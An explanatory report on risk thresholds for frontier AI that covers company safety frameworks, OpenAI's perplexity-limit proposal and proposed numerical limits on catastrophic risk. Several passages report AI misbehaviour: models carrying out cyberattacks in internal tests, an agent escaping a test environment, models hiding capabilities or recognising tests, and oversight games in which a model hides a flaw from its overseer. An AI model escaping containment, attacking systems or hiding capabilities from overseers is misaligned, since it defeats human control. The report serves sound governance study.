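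Suppose the model helps only with the second step. The yearly risk reaches the regulator's limit of 0.3% when the attackers' chance of completing that step rises from 5% to 7.5%. To test whether a model can give that much help, the company builds practice networks and counts how many the model can get through on its own. In trials with volunteers, each extra 10% of the networks that a model can get through adds one percentage point to the volunteers' chance of completing the second step. A model that can get through 25% of the networks would therefore raise the risk to the limit. The company sets its capability threshold lower, at 15%, because models sometimes improve sharply between tests.

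A new model then gets through 60% of the networks, which would raise the attackers' chance of succeeding at the second step to 11%. The company considers identity checks and a classifier that together would keep 15 of the 20 groups from getting the model's help.

| | Without the model | Model, no safeguards | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with the model's help | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Groups without it | 20 | 0 | 15 |
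| Yearly risk of the blackout | 0.20% | 0.44% | 0.26% |
| Added risk, in percentage points | – | 0.24 | 0.06 |

With these safeguards, the company can release the model. If the safeguards stopped only 10 groups, the added risk would be 0.12 points, and the company would need stronger ones.

The least certain number is the link between practice networks and real attacks. If each extra 10% of the networks added two percentage points instead of one, the model would reach the limit at 12.5% of the networks, and the company's threshold of 15% would be too high despite its safety margin. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. Still, a rough derivation lets critics challenge its assumptions, which they can't do when a company announces a threshold without one.

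In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that harm was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance when the people who would misuse a model cannot access it.

### The thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to have a simple if-then rule. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place immediately, it would reduce the interim risk "to acceptable levels". The rule therefore still relied on an unquantified risk limit.

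Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work and rules for regular reports on risk. It still includes capability thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research enough to double the pace at which capabilities improve.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses likelihoods in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and somewhat likely that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if they did. Unless such words stand for fixed probabilities, readers can't work out how much risk Anthropic is accepting. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and the precautions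 would fail is 2% if "very unlikely" means 5%, but 0.2% if it means 0.5%.

Risk ratings expressed in words can still show a change. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent security incidents, including one in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

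The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up entirely new routes, and needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious software flaws. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which could mean accepting a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

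Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how likely the harm is, so this comes closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's definition does. But the framework doesn't specify how much additional harm is too much.

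### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, tested whether such documents would let an outsider hold a company to any commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, it gives reasons, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

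Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". It was unclear who could make or veto these decisions.

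Companies could improve their scores by copying one another. One that adopted the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would score 54% overall. It would score 75% in risk governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions, but only 39% in analysing and evaluating risk, which includes risk tolerance. Even the best companies therefore have few good practices to copy in that area.

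The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague document may score badly. They also depend on the researchers' judgement and on a model of good risk management that SaferAI had helped develop. A company that deliberately relies on capability thresholds will score badly on risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues reasonably reply that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders can't see when that tolerance becomes laxer.

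### How a capability threshold can fail

In the blackout example, the company assumed that the model helps with only one step. Suppose a model gets through just under 25% of the practice networks, which on that assumption puts it barely within the risk limit. If it also raises the attackers' chances at each of the other two steps by half, the yearly risk rises from 0.2% to nearly 0.7%, and the added risk is almost five times the limit. Even then, none of the three abilities might look alarming when tested separately. A company can guard against this by testing whole attacks as well as individual skills.

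The danger can also grow while the model stays the same. If thieves stole the 60% model and published it, the safeguards would be useless and more groups could make an attempt. With 100 groups instead of 20, the yearly risk would be about 2.2%, and the added risk would be 20 times the limit. A company that reassesses a model only when its capabilities change would miss this increase.

Tests can miss abilities. If testers working with poor tools found that the same model got through only 10% of the networks, the company would release it without safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that future models might also hide dangerous capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes, but it considers strong covert capabilities unlikely.

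A company can rely less on tests by acting on the trend in its AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told American financial regulators on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, and declaring a threshold met too early is safer than declaring it too late.

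Finally, the company that sets a threshold can usually rewrite it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons before its August report. That alone isn't evidence of bad faith, since a company can learn that a threshold was badly drawn, and Anthropic announced three months later that it had met the one for AI research. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is fixing a threshold or avoiding it unless the company publishes the old text, the new text and its reasons.

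The larger change at Anthropic was its move away from firm promises to pause. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, defends this change. He writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if other developers did not, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

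The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, partly accepts this defence. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in choosing the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the reports and to approve the reviewers.

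The defence describes competition reasonably, but it also implies that a company may drop or weaken its own capability threshold when keeping it would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. This is the strongest argument for thresholds that several companies share.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman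 argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say that OpenAI bore "a real competitive cost" in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. If the model gives each piece of text that actually comes next a probability of one-half, its perplexity is 2. If it gives each piece a probability of one-quarter, its perplexity is 4, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm, also called pretraining loss:

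L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of pieces, called tokens, and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct one.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so its loss, which measures its prediction error, could serve as a common yardstick. Davidmanheim's LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Developers would commit to not crossing a limit until they reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

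A limit on perplexity falls between a compute threshold and a capability threshold. Developers can measure perplexity before the later stages of training, and it reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at the AI evaluation organisation METR who says this makes perplexity a better measure than compute alone, since much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

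There may be little time to agree on a numerical limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's data on 13 models that the company's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old rate and would take about seven weeks at the new one.

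### Kaplan's reply and other objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, a limit on loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

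Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without making it less capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train models, then go far past the limit once it was lifted.

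Comparing companies' models also takes care, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, and another's splits it into 350 tokens with an average loss of 0.50. Both have a total loss of 175, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks much closer to a limit on loss per token. Davidmanheim pointed out that a naive comparison would put Anthropic at this disadvantage. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment is easy, because a regulator could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

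Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions seem necessary because o1 and o3 show that a model can become much more capable with no change in its loss. A company that stayed within a perplexity limit would therefore have shown little about whether its model was safe to release. Perplexity would work better as an early warning, which is how Koessler and colleagues would use compute. A company could be required to stop and run further tests if its model's loss fell low enough, but it should still have to test models with higher loss.

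OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, what would happen to a company that didn't, or what evidence would be enough to move past a limit. In the LessWrong discussion, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone would soon be able to get strong evidence that continuing was safe, and preferred to cap the compute that companies may use. If he is right, the first limit would amount to a long pause, and every company waiting at it would have a reason to argue for a lower standard of proof.

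## What numerical limits have been proposed for frontier AI?

OpenAI's proposed limits would apply to how well a model predicts text. Few people have proposed numerical limits on the risk itself. In Koessler and colleagues' example of a risk threshold, a model must not make cybercriminals more than Y percentage points more likely to cause X amount of damage, with X and Y left unspecified. Other writers have given figures, but these cover different harms and periods, and some are only illustrations.

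### Russell's 1 in 100 million

The strictest well-known figure comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. He testified in December 2025 for the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said humanity would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to the background risk from asteroids.

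Russell reached the number differently in an interview for Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). If people accept a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, he argued, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. The journalist Tanit Koch reports a version of his argument in which the meltdown figure is 1 in a million, but the extinction limit is still 1 in 100 million.

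Actual nuclear limits are mostly looser than the one Russell started from. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects safety limits from many industries, lists yearly limits on core damage of 1 in 10,000 in the United States and 1 in 100,000 in France. The French limit is 1 in 10 million only for large releases of radioactive material. If Russell had started from the American limit on core damage and tightened it by the same 10 to 100 times, his result would have been 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

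How much Russell tightens the nuclear limit is also a matter of judgement, so his figure is better understood as a considered opinion than as one derived from nuclear rules. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill eight million times as many, and a risk-neutral limit would be 1 in 80 trillion.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three students proposed that AI companies calculate the Compton constant, the probability that powerful AI escapes human control, before they build superintelligence. Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), doesn't set a maximum acceptable value.

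They made a first attempt at the calculation with games in which one AI model tries to get something past another. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a program and a second model looks for it. They gave the models chess-style ratings, then calculated how often oversight would succeed if people used a trusted model to oversee a stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. When the last model was rated 400 points above the first overseer, oversight succeeded in 9.4% to 51.7% of cases, depending on the game. The highest rate came from a debating game in which a judge would be right half the time by guessing. The games were simplified and the models were told to misbehave, so the failure rates are not forecasts of a real escape.

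The paper's more useful contribution to setting limits is a formula for repeated risks. If each new system has a probability *p* of escaping, and a new system arrives every τ years, the time until the chance of keeping control falls to one-half is:

t = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*)

If each new system carries a 1% risk, this "control half-life" is 69 years with one new system a year and less than six years with one a month. A limit on the Compton constant would therefore do little to contain the total risk unless it also restricted how often companies could take that risk.

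The name recalls Arthur Compton's supposed limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere in the 1945 Trinity test. Kent gives the limit as three in a million, while Engels and colleagues give three in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* describes a 1959 interview in which Compton put the odds at "slightly less" than one in three million. The highest of these figures is about 90 times the lowest.

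The scientists' report contained no probability, so Trinity is a poor source for a limit and a better example of people going ahead without one. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that the report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". He compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources. That report also concluded that more research was needed, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

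### A limit for each kind of harm

NDTV reports that Russell has also urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Wasil and colleagues had already given example limits of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control, biological weapons and major cyberattacks, 1 in 10,000 for serious misinformation or discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for economic shocks and extreme concentrations of power.

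They offer the numbers only as illustrations and don't specify a time period. If the 1 in 100,000 limit applied to each model, and companies released 20 models a year for a decade, the total risk could reach about 1 in 500. The looser limit on concentrated power is also questionable, since a dictatorship with advanced AI might be harder to undo than a cyberattack.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from SaferAI, does specify the period its limits cover. One of its examples is "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At that rate, such damage would probably occur within seven years. The framework requires companies to justify any large departure from the limits in other industries, and this limit would be hard to justify unless "damage" included minor incidents.

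The framework treats the limit as a risk budget. A company that wants a model to excel at programming might allocate more of its budget to cyberattack risk and less to other dangers. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test must have a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. The framework describes linking test scores to risks in this way as still difficult, and recommends that regulators set the overall tolerance through a democratic process.

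### Berkeley's 25 percentage points

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. They limit how much a model may help an attacker, rather than the probability of a catastrophe, because estimates for rare events are so uncertain. A model is intolerable if it raises the chance of success of an attempted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by at least 25 percentage points. It is also intolerable if it takes a novice halfway to an expert's performance and the gain is at least 10 points.

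These limits were meant to leave a margin of safety, but the first one could allow a large increase in danger. Suppose attackers make four attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success. A model that raised this chance to 25% would stay just within the limit, but successful attacks would go from one every 25 years to one every year, on average. A limit on the expected number of successful attacks would avoid this problem.

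Raman and colleagues also suggest a limit for deception. They would treat a model as intolerable if it could tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, unless there was strong evidence that it shared its developers' aims. They have little confidence in this number, partly because a deceptive model could deliberately answer at random.

### Certifying a failure rate

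Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a method for certifying that an AI system meets a numerical limit. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. Testers then feed the system many slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper bound on how often it fails. The system passes if the bound is below the limit. The authority must announce its limit before anyone sees the results, much as Kent wanted for collider experiments.

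The worked example is a car's automatic braking system, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, taken from aviation. But the test counts errors per image, not per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a rate of one error in a billion images could mean an error about every 9,000 hours. The method also leaves out deliberate attacks, so it could not certify that a frontier model was safe from misuse.

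### Aaronson's 2%

In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a far looser limit on extinction risk. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of extinction from AI that they would accept, and puts his own at 2%. He reasons that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save it from them.

Häggström warns that this can't be a limit for each release, because if every new model carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would probably be gone after 35 releases. He doesn't name a limit of his own, and is wary of relying entirely on calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

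The table converts the proposals to yearly chances where possible.

| Proposal | Harm | Limit as stated | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year | the same |
| Wasil and colleagues | loss of control | 1 in 100,000, no period | 1 in 100,000, if the limit is yearly |
| Aaronson | human extinction | 2% in total | about 1 in 5,000, if spread over a century |
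| *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | damage to critical infrastructure | 10% per year | 1 in 10 |
| *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, fictional case | $500 million in damage | 1% per year | 1 in 100 |
| Raman and colleagues | a successful attack with weapons of mass destruction | 25 points added per attempt | depends on the number of attempts |
| Levy and Perl | failure of a car's braking system | 1 in a billion per hour | 1 in 2.5 million, for 400 hours of driving |

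The Compton constant is omitted because it doesn't come with a limit. Only Russell and Aaronson give a figure for the extinction risk they themselves consider acceptable, and Aaronson's is about 20,000 times higher than Russell's.

### Borrowing a limit from existing dangers

Russell's comparison with asteroids uses a natural danger as the standard. Our species has survived for roughly 200,000 years, which gives one way to estimate the total natural risk of extinction. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 2 in a billion. At 1 in 100,000 it would have been 14%, and at 1 in a million, 82%. A natural risk as high as 1 in 10,000 is therefore very hard to believe, with the caveat that only survivors can do this calculation. We can't use it to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 100 million, so Russell's figure has to rest on other evidence,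 such as how often large asteroids strike.

Humanity has survived its natural extinction risk, but that doesn't establish how much risk some people may impose on everyone else. A man's 1% chance of dying of natural causes this year doesn't give his neighbour permission to add another 1%. American nuclear regulators allowed a plant to add only 0.1% to certain background risks. Applying the same share to a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million would limit the risk from AI to 1 in 100 billion.

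Human-made risks are worse benchmarks because many people already consider them too high. The 46 experts on biological risk put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. A regulator that let AI add the same amount again would double a risk that governments are trying to reduce. Today's risk of nuclear war is a poor benchmark too, because nobody chose it as reasonable in exchange for something else.

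Everyday risks are a misleading guide to how much extinction risk is acceptable. A 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of dying in traffic is tolerable partly because the deaths happen separately and people benefit from travelling. The same yearly risk of extinction would add up to a 1% chance per century. People also reject a high chance of much smaller disasters. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* cites the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper whose 1-in-16 yearly chance of collapse was considered unacceptable.

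Benefits can justify a looser limit, as Aaronson argues, but whether they do depends on the alternatives. Suppose other threats carry a 3% risk of extinction this century and safe AI would remove them all. Building AI with a 2% risk of extinction would then be better than never building it. But if waiting ten years would halve the risk from AI while exposing humanity to a 0.3% risk from the other threats, the total risk would fall to about 1.3%. A 2% risk would then be too high, even though the benefits of AI hadn't changed.

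### The gap

Estimates of the actual danger are far above most of these limits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Whitworth lists estimates of 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

Most such estimates don't specify a time period, so it is easy to miscalculate how far they exceed the proposed limits. Dividing a 1-in-10 chance by Russell's 1 in 100 million gives a ratio of ten million, but the first figure is a total risk and the second is a yearly one. Russell says AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. This range is consistent with his limits if the risk is about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

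The next table uses two estimates. The higher one is the 10% chance within ten years that two Anthropic employees gave in September 2026, which is about 1% a year. The lower one is the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers, which is about 0.05% a year, assuming it covers a century.

| Limit | How far 10% in ten years exceeds it | How far 5% in a century exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1 in a billion per year | 10 million times | 500,000 times |
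| Russell, 1 in 100 million per year | 1 million times | 50,000 times |
| Wasil and colleagues, 1 in 100,000, if yearly | 1,000 times | 50 times |
| Aaronson, 2% in total | 5 times | 2.5 times |

The third row is the least exact because losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone, and the limit applies to one developer while the estimates cover the whole world. If ten developers each had that limit, the gaps in the row would shrink to factors of 100 and 5.

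The estimates could be badly wrong, but only an enormous error would close the gap with Russell's limit. If the higher estimate were 1,000 times too high, the true risk would still be 1,000 times what he would allow, though it would just meet the limit of 1 in 100,000. With Aaronson's 2% limit, a fivefold error would be enough to change the decision.

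## Can a numerical limit work when the risk cannot be measured?

Suppose a regulator bans any model with more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, and asks ten experts to estimate that chance for a new model. Nine say 1 in a million and the tenth says 10%. The mean is about 1%, which is 100 times the limit. The median, the middle of the ranked estimates, is 1 in a million, which is a hundredth of the limit. The regulator could therefore block the model or allow it, depending on whether it uses the mean or the median.

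Real surveys have a milder version of this problem. In the survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk on one question was 5%, but Kestin and Soares note that the mean was 16.2%. AI would therefore meet a 10% limit if the median were used, but not if the mean were.

The ten experts face deep uncertainty, meaning they cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them. More data about one input might not help, because the tenth expert may be considering a kind of disaster that the others left out. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that with frontier AI nobody can list all the relevant events, let alone say how likely each one is.

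### Averages, percentiles and ranges

The mean is the right figure if the regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. To pass, the developer would have to cut the risk a hundredfold, unless the regulator gave the tenth expert less than 0.1% of the weight, which would mean being more than 99.9% sure that this expert is wrong.

One person's estimate determines the result, because the other nine make up less than a ten-thousandth of the total. A developer who chose the panel could therefore pass by leaving out that one pessimist. A mean is also only a summary of opinions, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that its panel averages describe what experts believe, not how often disasters would happen.

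The median protects against one eccentric expert, but it doesn't reflect how worried the minority is. It would stay at 1 in a million if three of the nine experts changed their answers to 10%, then jump to 5% if a fourth did.

A more cautious regulator could require a high percentile of the estimates to fall below the limit. The model passes at the 80th percentile and fails at the 95th, where the estimate is at least 500 times the limit. The 90th percentile falls between the ninth and tenth experts, where common formulas give values from 1 in a million to 5%. With so few experts, choosing a percentile amounts to choosing whether to count the tenth expert's estimate.

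The regulator could also add a safety margin by tightening the limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. But a limit ten times tighter would not change the result here, since the median would still pass and the mean would still fail. A tenfold margin protects against errors of about a factor of ten, but these experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100,000.

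Another option is to describe the risk without a single number. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend estimating the risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a progression of methods, from naming the worst case to drawing a family of risk curves that also show how confident the analysts are.

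In this case the range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10. This describes the disagreement accurately, but the limit lies inside the range, so the regulator still needs a rule for deciding. If the rule requires the whole range to be below the limit, the developer must cut the risk a thousandfold to satisfy the tenth expert, and the most pessimistic person on any panel has a veto. It seems better to treat such a range as a reason to find out why the experts disagree.

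### Choices that hold up either way

The regulator may be able to avoid settling the disagreement by looking for a choice that is acceptable whoever is right, which planners call robust decision making. Suppose the disaster would kill a million people, and releasing the model to everyone would save 500 lives a year through faster medical research. Releasing it only to vetted laboratories would save 400 lives a year and cut the danger by 99.9%.

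| Option | Expected net lives saved per year, if the nine are right | If the tenth is right |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 499 | −99,500 |
| Release to vetted laboratories | 400 | 300 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

The vetted release is the best option if the tenth expert is right, and it saves only 99 fewer lives a year than the best option if the other nine are right. It would also just meet the limit by the tenth expert's estimate.

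This works only because the vetting is so effective. If it cut the danger by only 99%, the tenth expert would expect 1,000 deaths a year from the vetted release and a net loss of 600 lives. The regulator might then use minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. That shortfall is 499 lives for not releasing the model and 600 for the vetted release, so the regulator would hold the model back. But if a full release would save 700 lives instead of 500, the regulator would choose the vetted release. The regulator no longer has to agree on the probability of disaster, but the answer still depends on guesses about the benefits and the safeguards, and it covers only the possibilities that someone thought to include.

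### Putting the burden on the developer

Under the precautionary principle, authorities can act against a serious danger before anyone has proved that it exists. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a European court that interpreted the principle as putting health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. The paper also applies legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to AI. That principle is meant for worst cases whose probability nobody can estimate.

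*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) works out when this caution makes sense. It compares an option whose consequences people understand with one that could bring surprises. If most surprises are bad, an analysis of only the known risks will make the unfamiliar option look too good. The familiar option is better if its advantage when something unforeseen happens, weighted by how seriously the decision-maker takes that possibility, is greater than its disadvantage when nothing unforeseen happens.

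Even if nine out of ten experts put the risk within the limit, a precautionary regulator would require the developer to show that the tenth was wrong, or to reduce the risk until that expert's estimate also met the limit. This gives the work to the party with the money and access to the model, and gives the developer a reason to investigate awkward objections.

If the regulator demanded proof that no unknown danger existed, though, nobody could ever release anything. Caution can also be a harmful mistake. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a treaty to halt frontier AI. The far worse mistake would be wrongly refusing to sign, which could contribute to human extinction, but countries that wrongly signed could still lose medical and economic benefits and fall behind those that stayed out.

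Regulators often try to keep precaution reasonable by applying it only above a threshold probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) criticises using such a rule to decide which possibly sentient AI systems to protect, because people can't apply it with confidence if they can't tell whether a system meets the threshold. The same objection applies to catastrophes. If precaution starts at 1 in 10,000, the regulator still has to choose whether to compare the mean or the median risk estimate with that threshold.

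### The chance that the argument is wrong

The nine optimistic experts also have to consider that they may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

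Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in a million to the risk, making the total about 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the report is wrong, so a refined calculation that gave 1 in 10 billion would barely change the total.

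The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill. Experts in the physical sciences make mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because their model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients.

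The collider debate shows that the chance of an error in a safety argument can easily exceed the risk being estimated. The argument from exploding stars, which put the Brookhaven collider's risk at no more than 1 in 50 million, took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far more than 1 in 50 million. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw. The safety case had treated the Earth's survival as evidence, although nobody could have observed the alternative. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, at less than 1 in a trillion a year.

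Some physicists have given much lower figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure may follow from the physics, but nobody can be that sure they applied the physics correctly.

Ord and colleagues also considered a case in which society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. If the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it overconfident to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument for it.

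This correction barely changes an estimate like 10%, where a mistake could just as easily mean that the danger is smaller. An estimate of 1 in a billion can hardly get any lower, so the correction raises it. The same reasoning lowers estimates that are close to certainty, so people who are 99% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone should allow for a flaw in their own argument.

A more serious worry is that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related problem called Pascal's mugging, in which someone could block any activity by claiming it might cause a large enough disaster. It answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far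 from tiny.

Independent arguments are the best protection against a flawed one. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But nine experts who rely on the same data and assumptions are in effect making a single argument. If that argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the tenth expert's estimate of a 10% yearly risk would then be correct, the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.

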